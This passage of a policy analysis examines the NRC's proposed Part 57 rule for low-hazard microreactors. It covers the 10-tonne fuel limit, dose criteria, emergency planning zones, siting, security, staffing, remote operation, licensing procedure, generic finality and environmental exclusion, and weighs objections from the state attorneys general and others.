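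This answers the worry that a large conventional plant could qualify by buying land, because a plant that needs pumps to remove decay heat would fail the heat removal attribute. It is a weaker answer to the concern about events the analysis leaves out. The applicant uses its safety case to show that passive cooling is reliable, and the mass limit is meant to protect against errors in that safety case. Without the mass limit, the NRC would rely on the same evidence for both the dose and the attributes. A limit that does not depend on that evidence is worth having, even though heavy metal is a poor choice of quantity.

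The alternative the NRC itself mentions is a limit on the adiabatic heating rate. "Adiabatic" means that no heat escapes, so the test would measure how fast the core would warm up if all cooling failed. In its simplest form:

heating rate = P / (m × c)

P is the decay heat, m is the mass of the material that absorbs it, and c is that material's specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree.

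The fuel criterion would treat two reactors with the same mass of heavy metal alike, even if one would heat up much faster after losing its coolant. An hour after shutdown, a 300 MW water-cooled reactor with 10 tonnes of uranium in oxide fuel gives off about 3 MW of heat. With no water left around it, the fuel would at first warm by about 50 °C a minute, leaving operators very little time before it was damaged. A 30 MW reactor could contain the same mass of heavy metal in fuel embedded in 100 tonnes of graphite. It would give off 0.3 MW an hour after shutdown, and if the heat spread evenly, the fuel and graphite would warm by about 6 °C an hour.

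A heating-rate test would therefore measure one of the hazards the NRC wants the mass limit to control. It would also reward designers for adding material that absorbs heat, which improves safety. But it would be harder to apply than a mass limit, because applicants and NRC staff could disagree about which parts of the reactor count, how evenly the heat spreads and how hot the fuel may become. The test would also put no limit on the radioactive material in the core, so a very large reactor in a very large block of graphite might pass.

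The NRC staff's briefing mentions severe accident analysis as another possible replacement. It would show most directly what happens when safety systems fail, but it would also require much of the work that Part 57 is meant to spare applicants. A cap on fission products combined with a heating-rate limit would cover both of the NRC's stated purposes without that work.

### Disputes over the dose test

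Devanney thinks less of the dose criterion than of many other parts of the proposal, calling it "an exercise in probability manipulation". In Devanney's view, a well-connected applicant can hire consultants to produce the dose estimate it needs, partly by adjusting the site boundary. This risk is real for a maximum credible accident, because the result depends on how reliable the applicant says its systems are. It is smaller for a maximum hypothetical accident, which leaves probability out. The NRC wants applicants to discuss their choice of method with staff before they apply, which would reveal disagreements early but not remove them.

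Limiting total dose rather than dose rate does not prove, as a second complaint holds, that the NRC still assumes every bit of radiation adds proportionally to cancer risk. Whatever a regulator believes about very small doses, it could limit the total dose in an accident because the total is simple to calculate and compare with emergency guides. The NRC's stated aim is to give assurance that an accident would cause no acute radiation harm.

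### Several reactors on one site

The mass limit applies to each reactor, even if a plant has many. Twelve reactors with 10 tonnes each would hold 120 tonnes, which is within the range of the large water-cooled reactors in the NRC's comparison. At 300 MW each, their combined power would exceed that of a typical large unit. A per-reactor limit makes sense if an accident can affect only one reactor at a time. Otherwise, the dose test has to limit the harm from the plant as a whole.

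Critics disagree about whether the criterion covers one reactor or several at the same site. Devanney reads it as covering a single isolated reactor, and doubts anyone could be certain that trouble in one of twelve NuScale modules sharing a pool would not spread to the others. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance reads the same section as requiring applicants to consider accidents at several reactors even if the reactors are independent, which it considers unprecedented. It points out that the NRC's existing siting rules require accidents at several reactors to be considered together only if the reactors are so closely connected that an accident in one could affect the safe operation of another. The Alliance wants the NRC to delete the words "nuclear plant design" from section 57.25 so that Part 57 follows the same principle.

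NRC staff have confirmed the stricter reading. According to Dickson and colleagues, the 1 rem criterion applies to the site as a whole, and a plant with several reactors has to set its boundary accordingly. Even if the reactors share no equipment, the applicant has to consider events such as earthquakes that could damage all of them at once.

The Alliance is right that this goes beyond the older siting rule, but the staff have the better argument on safety. Reactors that are otherwise independent can still rely on the same ground, weather and power lines. At Fukushima, one earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Such events matter more when a business model puts many small reactors on one site. Because the mass limit applies to each reactor separately, nothing else in the entry criteria would account for them.

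### The rule's current status

The NRC (2026) announced the proposal on 24 April 2026, two months after the executive order's deadline. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 1 May, and the public had until 15 June to comment. In May, NRC staff expected to publish the final rule on 1 December, about a week after the order's 23 November deadline.

Part 57 was still a proposal in late October. Hale reported then that the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations to become final under the order was a different rule, on the use of evidence from government demonstration reactors. No reports of a final Part 57 had appeared by 23 November. The NRC could still change or remove the 10-tonne limit. Under the proposal, the final rule would take effect 30 days after publication.

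## Emergency planning, siting and security scaled to the possible dose

A reactor's owner must also prepare for emergencies, choose a suitable site and protect the fuel from theft and sabotage. The first two duties depend largely on the dose an accident could cause beyond the site fence. Protection against theft depends on how useful the fuel would be to someone building a weapon, which has little to do with the reactor's power.

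| | Large power reactor | Research reactor | Microreactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning zone | about 10 miles, plus 50 miles for food and water | from the reactor building to 800 metres beyond it | area where the dose could exceed 1 rem in 96 hours; no zone under Part 57 |
| Population nearby | guidance favours thinly populated areas | often a city or campus | may be dense if the calculated dose is low |
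| Theft category of fresh fuel | low | low to high | often moderate |

### The 10-mile zone around large plants

An emergency planning zone is an area for which authorities plan how to protect the public in an emergency. Large American plants have two. Within about 10 miles (16 km), the plans cover sheltering and evacuation from a passing plume. Within about 50 miles, they cover contaminated food and water.

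The NRC adopted these distances in 1980 on the advice of a joint NRC-EPA task force. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) explains that the task force considered several possible grounds for the distances, including risk, cost-effectiveness and the consequences of a range of accidents, and chose the last. On this basis, plans should reduce the dose to the public in any of a range of accidents, including severe ones, that could cause doses above the EPA's emergency guides.

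A large plant's emergency plan must meet 16 standards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the part covering the surrounding area, and the owner must hold an exercise with outside responders at least every two years, according to *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?* (2020) from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear International.

The 1980 rule allowed the NRC to set other distances case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for any reactor below 250 MW. The agency licensed three small power plants with 5-mile zones: the water-cooled Big Rock Point (240 MW) and La Crosse (165 MW), and the helium-cooled Fort St. Vrain (842 MW).

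### Distances by power for research reactors

Research reactor owners can take their emergency planning zone from a table in ANSI/ANS-15.16, an industry standard that dates from 1982. The current edition is ANSI's *Emergency Planning for Research Reactors* (2015). The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review and Evaluation of Emergency Plans*, which its staff have used since 1983, gives the same distances. The distances are measured from the operations boundary, usually the reactor building.

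| Licensed thermal power | Acceptable zone |
|---|---|
| up to 2 MW | the operations boundary |
| above 2 and up to 10 MW | 100 metres |
| above 10 and up to 20 MW | 400 metres |
| above 20 and up to 50 MW | 800 metres |
| above 50 MW | case by case |

The distances in the table increase with power more steeply than dispersion alone would suggest. If a plume's concentration falls with the square of the distance, doubling the release increases the distance to a given dose by about 40 per cent, but the distance in the table quadruples from 10 to 20 MW. The review plan cites two dispersion handbooks and a 1975 reactor safety study as its basis, but does not show the calculation.

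An owner can also calculate a zone, which must be large enough that nobody outside it would receive more than 1 rem to the whole body or 5 rem to the thyroid. The table gives MIT's 6 MW reactor a 100-metre zone, although members of the public can stand 21 metres away. The reactor's highest calculated whole-body dose was 0.3 rem, so a calculation might justify a smaller zone or none.

Research reactors use the same emergency classes as power plants, but most leave out the highest. A projected dose at the site boundary of 15 millirem in 24 hours is an "unusual event", 75 millirem an "alert" and 375 millirem a "site area emergency". A "general emergency" begins at 1 rem, and the NRC does not consider it credible for most research reactors. The NRC does not require FEMA to take part in planning for research reactors, and asks for its help only if an owner identifies a credible accident that could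 cause doses outside the site above the 1 rem or 5 rem guide.

### How the zone can shrink to the fence

The 10-mile zone was too large for many of the designs that companies began to propose in the 2000s, and case-by-case decisions made planning hard to predict. In 2023 the NRC therefore adopted section 50.160 of its regulations as an alternative. It is open to small modular reactors of up to 1,000 MW of heat per module, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and new non-power facilities.

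Under this rule, the applicant works out the zone from two criteria. The first is whether a member of the public could receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release, taking into account the likelihood of the accident, its source term and timing, and the weather. The second is whether people there would need prompt protective measures planned in advance. A slow release might give authorities enough time to organise a response without such a plan.

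Suppose that the dose over 96 hours would be 4 rem at 100 metres from a reactor and falls with the square of the distance, reaching 1 rem at 200 metres. If the fence is at 150 metres, the dose there would be 1.8 rem, and the zone could extend 50 metres beyond the site. To keep the zone within the site, the company could buy the extra land or produce evidence that the release would be half as large, which would bring the 1 rem line in to about 140 metres.

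Those 50 metres make a large difference to the owner's duties. Section 50.160, in the eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors*, lists nine subjects that a plan must cover only if the zone extends beyond the site boundary. They include agreements with state and local agencies, an evacuation time estimate, information for residents, and exercises with outside responders.

Even if the emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary, the owner still needs an emergency team that can assess the accident, measure releases and recommend protective measures to outside authorities. The owner must also offer site training to any outside organisation that may respond, and consider whether an accident at a neighbouring factory or military base could disrupt its plans.

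### The last line of defence

In *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0001* (2023), Jeff Baran, then an NRC commissioner, argued against emergency planning zones that end at the site boundary, because emergency plans exist partly for accidents the safety analysis missed. He accepted smaller zones for smaller reactors, but noted that the NRC had never licensed a commercial nuclear power plant whose zone stopped at the site boundary. Local responders around such a plant would have only their general disaster plan, and FEMA would no longer check whether they were ready for a radioactive release.

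FEMA doubted that such general plans would be adequate. It told the NRC that an "ad hoc approach" made an uncoordinated response much more likely. New Jersey's officials said that exercises let the people who would manage an emergency get to know each other first. The NRC's advisory committee called emergency preparedness "the last line of defense". It recommended in 2021 that FEMA be able to review the plans whatever the size of the zone, because new technologies have little operating experience and companies run reactors differently from universities.

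Christopher Hanson, then chair of the NRC, took the opposite view. In a statement quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Moves Forward on Emergency Preparedness*, he argued that formal plans for an area the plume would not reach might increase public confidence but not public safety, so the NRC would have no regulatory basis for requiring them. Utility Dive reported that the industry's trade group praised the final rule, while the Union of Concerned Scientists called the decision "reckless".

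Hanson's argument holds if the dose calculation is right. Critics worry that it may be wrong, and section 50.160 leaves some room for error because it takes an accident's likelihood into account. An accident that would cause a dose far above 1 rem beyond the site boundary need not enlarge the emergency planning zone if the applicant persuades the NRC that it is improbable enough.

A separate licensing proposal from the summer of 2026 would set a numerical threshold for events improbable enough to leave out of safety analyses under Parts 50 and 52. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes draft guidance that would generally let applicants omit initiating events expected less than once in a million years per reactor. If each of the 2,235 applicants the NRC assumes for Part 57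 ran one reactor, an event at exactly that rate would happen about once in 450 years across all of them. That is rare, but a reactor faces many kinds of event, and the estimated rates for new designs are based on little experience.

If each of those 2,235 reactors needed an exercise with outside responders every two years, FEMA and local agencies would have to take part in more than 1,100 exercises a year. A FEMA review of each plan, as the advisory committee recommended, would cost far less and would still involve someone who did not write or approve the safety analysis. That seems a sensible minimum, at least until a design has some operating history.

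Baran wanted to go further and require a written finding from the NRC, FEMA and the host state that the offsite response would be adequate. Section 50.160 does not require this, and it sets no interval for exercises and no fixed zone for food and water. NRC staff had argued that authorities could act quickly without a food zone, citing past recalls of spinach and eggs. FEMA answered that the food in those cases had already reached the market and that people had fallen ill or died.

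Part 57 would drop the planning zone for reactors that qualify. This is consistent with section 50.160, because those reactors must already meet the 1 rem limit. The Part 57 test is also stricter in some ways, since it counts the dose over the whole accident instead of 96 hours, and an applicant who uses a maximum hypothetical accident cannot dismiss a severe release as unlikely. But the owner would still rely on one calculation both to qualify for the lighter rules and to justify not planning for an error in that calculation.

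### Distance from towns and cities

The NRC has traditionally kept large reactors away from cities, however good their safety equipment. Its siting regulations require an exclusion area under the owner's control, with a low population zone around it. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of that zone. Under NRC guidance, the average population density within 20 miles of the reactor should not exceed 500 people per square mile, or about 630,000 people in total.

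In 2022 the Commission relaxed the population density guidance for advanced reactors. The limit now applies only out to twice the distance at which a person could receive 1 rem in the month after an accident. If that distance is 200 metres, the limit extends 400 metres from the reactor instead of 20 miles. According to *The Case Against Jeff Baran*, a critical account by the Breakthrough Institute, Baran cast the only vote against the change, which would let companies put small advanced reactors at retiring coal plants.

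Part 57 would allow reactors in population centres if they meet the 1 rem criterion. The NRC expects their siting to resemble that of research reactors and other non-power facilities, which operate in both sparsely and densely populated areas.

A dose limit protects each neighbour equally, regardless of how many neighbours there are. About 600 people live within a kilometre of a reactor at a density of 500 per square mile, and about 12,000 at 10,000 per square mile. None of them would receive more than 1 rem if the dose analysis is right, but an error would endanger twenty times as many people at the denser site, and they would have no evacuation plan. Distance and emergency planning used to provide separate protection against such errors, but Part 57 would let an applicant give up both on the basis of the same calculation.

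The proposal would also reduce the work of studying a site. Applicants could use existing data from federal, state or other organisations if the data meet the NRC's quality standards. This could save a company from collecting its own records of weather or earthquakes at each of a hundred sites. The applicant would still have to show that the data fit the location, since wind records from an airport may not match conditions in a narrow valley a few miles away.

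### A dose calculated without safety equipment

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the 2026 proposal as possibly the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The proposal would take a different approach to siting, sorting power reactors by their unmitigated dose. This is the dose at the edge of the exclusion area if an external event such as an earthquake caused safety equipment to fail throughout the plant.

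An analyst estimating a reactor's unmitigated dose may consider only the physical and chemical properties of the radioactive material and the highest temperature it would reach without cooling. The estimate excludes any protection from pumps, filters or the building. A reactor with an unmitigated dose below 25 rem would be in Tier 1, and one with a higher dose would be in Tier 2. Draft guidance further divides reactors into five siting categories, each linked to an earthquake design standard.

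The 25 rem line sorts reactors rather than limiting the dose people may receive. Equipment has to withstand rarer earthquakes and floods if its failure would cause a higher dose. The IAEA's first test for earthquakes is similar, but it assumes that the whole inventory escapes, while the NRC's method gives credit for fuel that retains its fission products.

That credit can decide which tier a reactor falls into. In the earlier example, a 1 MW reactor that lost all its iodine-131 would cause a dose of 280 rem. To keep the dose below 25 rem, the fuel would have to retain about 91 per cent of the iodine. TRIGA fuel at 400 °C would retain far more than that, since it releases only about one part in 42,000, but fuel that melted as MIT's plates do in the assumed accident would not retain enough.

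The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the approach and called it "a worthy objective". Its main technical reservation concerned sudden power surges. In some microreactor designs, a surge that the control rods failed to stop could do much more harm than a loss of cooling. The draft guidance is unclear on whether applicants must include such a surge in their calculations. This gap is important because a calculation that assumes the pumps fail but the control rods work would understate the hazard of those designs.

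The committee also worried about how the public would react to the figures. A company might describe its microreactor as extremely safe while its application gave an unmitigated dose of hundreds of rem. The committee advised the NRC to choose its words carefully, since the figure describes unrealistic conditions and is used only to decide how robust the equipment must be. The number could still help neighbours see how much their safety depends on the equipment working.

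In July, NRC staff hoped to complete the rule by the end of the year, according to the transcript of the *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026). The rule on government test data came first, on 22 October (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

### Why security follows a different scale

Security rules address sabotage and theft. A saboteur might try to cause a release, and the possible harm depends on the same radioactive inventory and barriers as in an accident. Large power reactors need armed guards mainly to prevent sabotage. Theft is a concern even at a reactor with almost no fission products, because it may still contain material that could be used in a weapon.

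Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors use as fuel. Regulators treat uranium as highly enriched, and potentially usable in a weapon, once that share reaches 20 per cent. NRC regulations set three categories of protection based on the type and quantity of material. The table gives the amounts of uranium-235 for each.

| Category | Enriched to 20% or more | Enriched to between 10% and 20% | Enriched to less than 10% |
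|---|---|---|---|
| I, highest protection | 5 kg or more | none | none |
| II, moderate | more than 1 kg | 10 kg or more | none |
| III, low | more than 15 g | more than 1 kg | 10 kg or more |

Plutonium reaches the highest category at 2 kg. Reactor power does not appear anywhere in the scheme.

Security categories can rank reactors in the opposite order from their possible accident doses. A large power reactor with 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent holds 5 tonnes of uranium-235, but its fresh fuel is in Category III because a thief would have to enrich it much further to make a bomb. A microreactor with 10 tonnes of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent holds almost 2 tonnes of uranium-235 and is in Category II. A research reactor with only 6 kg of uranium-235 in fresh fuel enriched to 93 per cent is in Category I, even if its worst accident would give neighbours a fraction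 of a rem.

Radioactivity can make fuel harder to steal. The NRC relaxes some of its strictest requirements for fuel that gives off more than 100 rem an hour at a distance of about a metre, because anyone handling it without shielding would soon become seriously ill. Fuel from a reactor that runs often at high power reaches that level, but fuel in a critical assembly, which runs at almost no power, can remain nearly as easy to handle as when it was new. A critical assembly may therefore need the most protection against theft, even though it has the least radioactivity to release in an accident.

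Part 57 would have separate sections on physical security and on accounting for nuclear material, so a low accident dose would not determine how well an owner must guard the fuel. Computer security requirements would depend on the possible consequences of an attack. Owners of factory-fuelled microreactors would also have to protect the nuclear material during transport.

MIT's planned change of fuel shows that theft risk and calculated accident dose can move in opposite directions. Low-enriched uranium would make the reactor a much less attractive target for thieves, but the calculated dose would be higher, partly because the newer analysis assumes that one more fuel plate melts.

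## Staffing, quality assurance and review procedure for low-hazard reactors

Under the proposed Part 57, reactors with a low calculated accident dose would also have lighter rules inside the plant and a shorter licensing procedure. Most of these changes would apply to every reactor that meets the entry criteria, but the staffing rules would also depend on whether anyone has to act to keep the dose below 1 rem.

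### Who may run the reactor

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for anyone who handles a reactor's controls, even if the reactor would shut down and cool without help. The NRC therefore cannot abolish operator licensing for the simplest designs, but it proposes a much lighter form of it. A plant is "operator-independent" if nobody has to do anything in an accident to keep the dose below 1 rem, and "operator-dependent" otherwise.

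| | Operator-independent plant | Operator-dependent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | one general licence covers all qualified operators | the NRC licenses each operator |
| Training programme | the company's own, without NRC approval | needs NRC approval |
| Examination | the company examines, using methods the NRC has approved | licensing examination approved by the NRC |
| What the NRC receives | a list of operators once a year | an application for each operator |

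Nobody would have to apply for the general licence. The company would train and examine its staff and name them as operators, though the NRC could still bar an individual. The company could train them on a partial simulator or on the reactor itself instead of a full replica of the control room. According to Dickson and colleagues, operators at operator-dependent plants would also have to pass a medical examination.

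The NRC's reason is that operators of these reactors would have little part in preventing or limiting accidents. They would still need the means to shut the reactor down immediately by hand, and could depart from the licence conditions in an unforeseen emergency. The NRC would also approve each plant's staffing plan, and the company would need a licence amendment to change that plan.

Fitness-for-duty programmes, which cover drug and alcohol testing and fatigue, follow a similar division. A company could write its own programme if the plant needs no operator action to keep the dose below 1 rem, or if no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose above that level. Other companies could choose between the full rules for today's power reactors and a shorter set written for Part 57. The shorter set would allow hair or saliva samples, remote supervision of sample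 collection, and video monitoring of behaviour.

As the NRC explains the proposal, a plant could write its own fitness-for-duty programme if it either needs no help from its staff or is not vulnerable to their mistakes. A reactor that meets the first condition would therefore qualify even if it failed the second, for example because a technician could reassemble a control rod drive wrongly. The general licence for operators depends only on the first condition. For control room design, the NRC considers both conditions, and requires extra attention to human factors if either an essential action or a credible error could affect whether the plant meets the dose limit. Requiring both conditions for the lighter staff rules would be more consistent, and would add no burden at a plant where mistakes are harmless.

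### Remote operation and inspection

Part 57 would allow a control room outside the site boundary. The NRC distinguishes remote monitoring, in which people elsewhere only watch the plant's data, from remote operation, in which they also control the reactor. In autonomous operation, the plant performs its functions without human intervention or outside commands. Applicants would have to describe the equipment and procedures for whichever they want to use. The NRC has not set detailed safety standards for any of the three, and has asked the public for views on remote and autonomous operation.

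The attorneys general of New Mexico, California, seven other states and the District of Columbia object to this order of events in their *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), filed on 15 June. They argue that the NRC should settle the safety criteria before it licenses plants designed around remote control. In 2020, an NRC staff paper had listed autonomous and remote operation among the unresolved policy questions for microreactors.

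They also endorse a warning from Connecticut's energy and environment department that if a hundred identical reactors use the same software and communications system, one cyberattack or programming fault could affect all of them. The dose near each plant might still be below 1 rem, but the company would have to send people to many sites at once. Connecticut recommends safety limits that no remote command can override, and a plan for who would take over locally if the connection failed. Both measures would be useful even if the dose calculations are right.

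The NRC does not expect to station a full-time resident inspector at any Part 57 plant. It would make targeted inspections, with a right of unfettered access, and review each plant's performance. It would not stage mock attacks to test the guards. The main justification is the low hazard, but with 2,235 applicants over 40 years, the NRC would also need a very large corps of inspectors to assign one to each plant.

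The attorneys general worry that defects would go unnoticed at a plant with no inspector and, in some cases, no staff. Research reactors have no resident inspectors either, but the people who work with them every day can notice a leak or an odd noise. In one area, the NRC would require more of unstaffed plants. Owners of those that use uranium enriched well above the level in ordinary power reactor fuel would have to take a physical inventory of it at least every six months, instead of every twelve. The NRC could apply the same reasoning to safety inspections.

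### Quality assurance and the choice of standards

Quality assurance is the planned checking that gives an owner confidence that equipment will work when needed. It covers design, purchasing, manufacture and construction. Power reactor owners follow the NRC's Appendix B requirements. A Part 57 applicant could instead choose a programme accepted in industry, much as research reactor owners use ANSI/ANS-15.8, a 1995 standard reaffirmed in 2018.

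The NRC gives a commercial reason for this change. The number of suppliers qualified to make nuclear-grade parts has fallen for decades, while new reactors, restarted plants and repairs to existing ones all compete for those parts. Other quality standards now share many elements with the nuclear ones. Letting applicants use these other standards may bring good manufacturers from other industries into the market, which could reduce shortages and costs.

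Applicants could also choose the engineering codes for their design, including foreign codes the NRC has never used in licensing. They would have to name each code and show that it is applicable, adequate and sufficient. They could redefine many terms in Part 57, but not those Congress defined, such as "special nuclear material". The safety analysis would have to support any new definition.

One such term is "safety-related". Quality assurance and many of the design requirements apply to safety-related equipment. Under Part 57, "construction" would mean only work on safety-related equipment and security features, so the definition also affects what a company may build before it has a permit. An applicant that defines the term narrowly could exempt a pump or a wall from all these rules.

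The attorneys general argue that the NRC has handed its main job to the companies it regulates by letting applicants choose their definitions, standards, quality programmes and method of accident analysis. They want the NRC to set technical criteria for each type of reactor and fuel. If it does not yet know enough to write them, they think it should slow down and apply cautious standards until it does. They also point out that states and residents would have few fixed benchmarks against which to judge an application.

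The NRC responds that no single list of standards would fit every design. Its existing codes are mostly for water-cooled plants, and a requirement for a high-pressure vessel makes little sense for a tank of molten salt at low pressure. Applicants would propose standards, but the NRC would decide case by case whether to accept them, so the attorneys general go too far when they say this transfers the decision to industry. Their point about benchmarks is stronger, because if the rule does not settle which standards are good enough, NRC staff have to do so during each review of a new design, which takes time the NRC hopes to save.

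It is also unclear how well a research reactor standard suits mass production. A university builds one reactor and may run it for fifty years, whereas a factory could repeat a welding fault in dozens of reactors before anyone found it. Passive designs rely heavily on good manufacturing because they have less equipment to compensate for a bad part. But a factory can also inspect hundreds of welds of the same type and learn from each one.

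### One application and one review

Instead of making its case twice, with a preliminary design first, a company under Part 57 would submit one joint application for the construction permit and the operating licence, with the final design from the start. The procedure would have five steps:

1. The company submits the final design, its plans for running the plant, and information about the site.
2. NRC staff review safety, security and environmental effects, while the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concentrates on whatever is new or unusual in the design.
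3. The Commission holds its mandatory hearing, and people whom the project may affect get one opportunity to request a contested hearing.
4. The NRC issues the construction permit and the company builds the reactor.
5. The NRC checks that the finished plant matches the approved design and issues the operating licence.

With a single review, the regulator does not examine the same questions twice, and the company and the public know the final design before construction starts. However, opponents lose the second opportunity for a hearing, when they would know more about how construction had gone.

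The NRC believes it could issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, compared with the 18 months that Executive Order 14300 allows for a final decision on a new reactor. To meet the 6-to-12-month target, the application must be complete, NRC staff must not need to request more information, the company must build on time, and any contested hearing must end quickly.

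Because the operating licence comes last, the 6 to 12 months include construction. That is plausible for the fiftieth copy of a reactor delivered by truck, but much less so for a first design. The safety review for Abilene Christian University's 1 MW reactor took 22 months and led only to a construction permit.

Hearings could become shorter still. The NRC asked whether Part 57 should use the "highly expedited" procedures it published in the Federal Register in March 2026. The attorneys general say such procedures tend to limit written submissions, the exchange of evidence and cross-examination, and they oppose using them for microreactors. Connecticut would allow them only where the NRC has already resolved the main technical issues.

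The NRC's expected savings, $3.76 billion or $11.84 billion depending on the discount rate, come to about $1.7 million or $5.3 million for each assumed applicant. The attorneys general object that the NRC based its demand forecast partly on a paper by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and left out costs to states and local governments. Those costs might include training a fire brigade that has never dealt with radiation. They are probably small for one site, but few of the savings would go to the governments that pay them.

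### Approving a design for later copies

The first applicant for a design could ask for "generic finality". If the NRC granted it, questions settled in the first review would count as settled in later applications that use the same design, and those reviews would cover only the new site and the new applicant. A company could get a similar result with a manufacturing licence, which approves a design for factory production.

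Suppose the NRC approves a reactor in Texas with generic finality, and another company then applies to build a copy in Vermont. A Vermont resident could argue that the river there floods more severely than the design allows, but could not reopen the question of whether the shutdown system is reliable, because the NRC settled it in the Texas case.

The NRC recognises that this is hard on people who did not know that the Texas case would affect them. When deciding who may take part in such a case, it would therefore consider that a person far from the first site may have an interest in the design. But people would have to discover the case in time, find experts and raise a technical objection to a reactor that nobody had yet proposed to build near them.

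Missing that chance could also prevent them from challenging the decision in court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), which the attorneys general cite, the Supreme Court held that only an applicant or someone who has successfully joined a licensing case can challenge its outcome in court. The attorneys general expect later opponents to need a waiver from the NRC to reopen a settled issue. A federal appeals court found in 2016 that the agency had "rarely, if ever" granted one.

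Joint applications could also cover many reactors, or a large area in which the company would pick exact sites later. The NRC would review the whole area first, and the company would follow an approved procedure to check that each site fell within the limits. In an emergency such as a natural disaster, a reactor might then get permission to operate within days of the company choosing a site. A single Federal Register notice is a poor way to tell everyone in such an area about what may be their only hearing. Connecticut suggests that the NRC also write directly to the governments of the affected states, which would take little time or money.

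Finality makes errors in a standard design more serious, since one error could affect the whole fleet. The attorneys general acknowledge that the NRC would keep its power to order any change needed for adequate protection, but they want it to add a procedure for finding and correcting faults across a fleet, with mandatory reports from owners and notice to the host states.

The attorneys general also object to a change in how later applicants may depart from an approved design. At present, the Commission must find special circumstances that outweigh any loss of safety from reduced standardisation. Part 57 would require only an analysis of each departure, which opponents could contest at the hearing. The NRC would still have to review the application and make its safety findings, so the attorneys general overstate the change when they describe it as approval without review unless somebody objects.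 But nobody would have to weigh the benefit of a departure against the value of standardisation, which is the main reason for approving a design only once.

### Fuel at the factory

Loading fuel traditionally marks the start of a reactor's operation, so a factory that fuelled reactors before shipping them might have needed an operating licence. In SECY-24-0008, NRC staff proposed that a fuelled reactor with features that prevent a chain reaction, such as extra neutron absorbers, should not count as operating until those features are removed. The Commission agreed in June 2025.

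Part 57 would build on that decision. A factory would need a manufacturing licence and a licence to hold nuclear material, and qualified fuel handlers would have to load the fuel. The reactor could leave the factory only for export or for a site with a construction permit, and the features would stay in place during the journey. The NRC argues that the fuel inside such a reactor presents the same kind of nuclear hazard as fuel in a licensed store. This holds as long as the features survive a road accident or a flood, so their design matters more than the legal definition.

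A second paper, SECY-25-0052, covered "nth-of-a-kind" reactors, meaning new units of a design the NRC has already approved. Dickson and colleagues list the Commission's decisions on both papers among the foundations of Part 57.

### Why every reactor needs its own licence

The NRC concluded from the wording of the Atomic Energy Act that a whole reactor cannot have a general licence. The Act defines "utilization facilities" in two parts. The first covers complete devices, among which the NRC counts every reactor, and the second covers "any important component part especially designed" for such a device. The Act allows general licences only for facilities under the second part. The Commission can therefore grant one for a component, but only Congress could extend that power to a complete reactor, however small.

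The NRC would use the power it has to let companies begin construction before they get a permit. The conditions are strict:

- The NRC has accepted the company's joint application for review.
- The application uses a reactor with a manufacturing licence, and a plant design that somebody has already built under NRC oversight and put into operation.
- The design qualifies for the exclusion from environmental review.
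- The company has its other permits, the federal environmental consultations are complete, and there is a plan to repair any damage to the site.
- No reactor, nuclear fuel or other radioactive material for the plant comes to the site.

The company would build at its own risk, since the NRC could still refuse the construction permit.

The attorneys general argue that this general licence, generic finality and a quick final review together amount to a general licence for the whole reactor. They quote another commenter, who warned the NRC against combining exemptions to "reach an outcome the statute prohibits outright". They also claim that the NRC treats the reactor as a component, which would let a company ship fuelled reactors around the country under a general licence.

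The second claim does not match the proposal. The general licence covers only construction at the site, and it expressly bars the reactor from the site until the NRC has issued a permit. Manufacture, construction of the complete plant and operation would each need a specific licence. The first argument is stronger, because a company that has already spent millions of dollars on buildings will press hard for its permit, and NRC staff may hesitate to demand changes that would mean tearing up concrete. The conditions reduce this risk by limiting early construction to designs that already have a working example.

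### Leaving out the environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. An agency can exempt a category of decisions that normally has no significant effects, which is called a categorical exclusion. The NRC would create one for Part 57 reactors that meet four conditions:

- The site is on land that earlier development has already disturbed.
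- The cooling system takes no water directly from rivers, lakes or groundwater, and discharges none into them.
- Air emissions are below federal thresholds.
- The project complies with state and local requirements such as zoning.

The reactor and site must also fall within the limits of the NRC's general study of new reactors, and there must be no significant new information. The study found that effects on many subjects would be small at any site within those limits. The NRC considers radiological effects small if doses and releases stay within its regulations. A project that does not qualify would still need an environmental report or assessment.

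The four conditions are sensible for one reactor on an old factory site. The attorneys general are more concerned about the total effect of a large fleet, especially its spent fuel. They criticise the NRC for not analysing the extra waste and for comparing the proposal only with doing nothing. They cite an estimate that TRISO fuel leaves 10 to 16 times as much spent fuel by volume as ordinary fuel for the same energy. Much of that volume is graphite, so the spent fuel is not 10 to 16 times as radioactive, but it still needs storage space and containers, which none of the conditions covers.

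### Less scrutiny for untested designs

The attorneys general, who do not oppose microreactors or every form of faster licensing, object mainly that the NRC would relax many protections at once for designs with no commercial operating record. For example, several microreactor designs cool the core with heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, but a 2025 review by Idaho National Laboratory found gaps in what researchers know about how heat pipes behave in accidents. Data on new fuels are also incomplete.

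They doubt that research reactors are a good precedent. By their account, a typical university TRIGA may hold 12 to 25 kg of uranium, while a Part 57 reactor could hold hundreds of times as much. They also want to keep the single failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one major component fails. Part 57's dose test includes an assumed failure of this kind, but the NRC has asked whether the criterion is necessary for such reactors.

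The NRC reasons that a reactor meeting the entry criteria should not be able to seriously harm people nearby, so it does not need the staff, inspections and procedures of a plant that could. Applicants would still have to support their claims with evidence, and the advisory committee would look closely at anything new.

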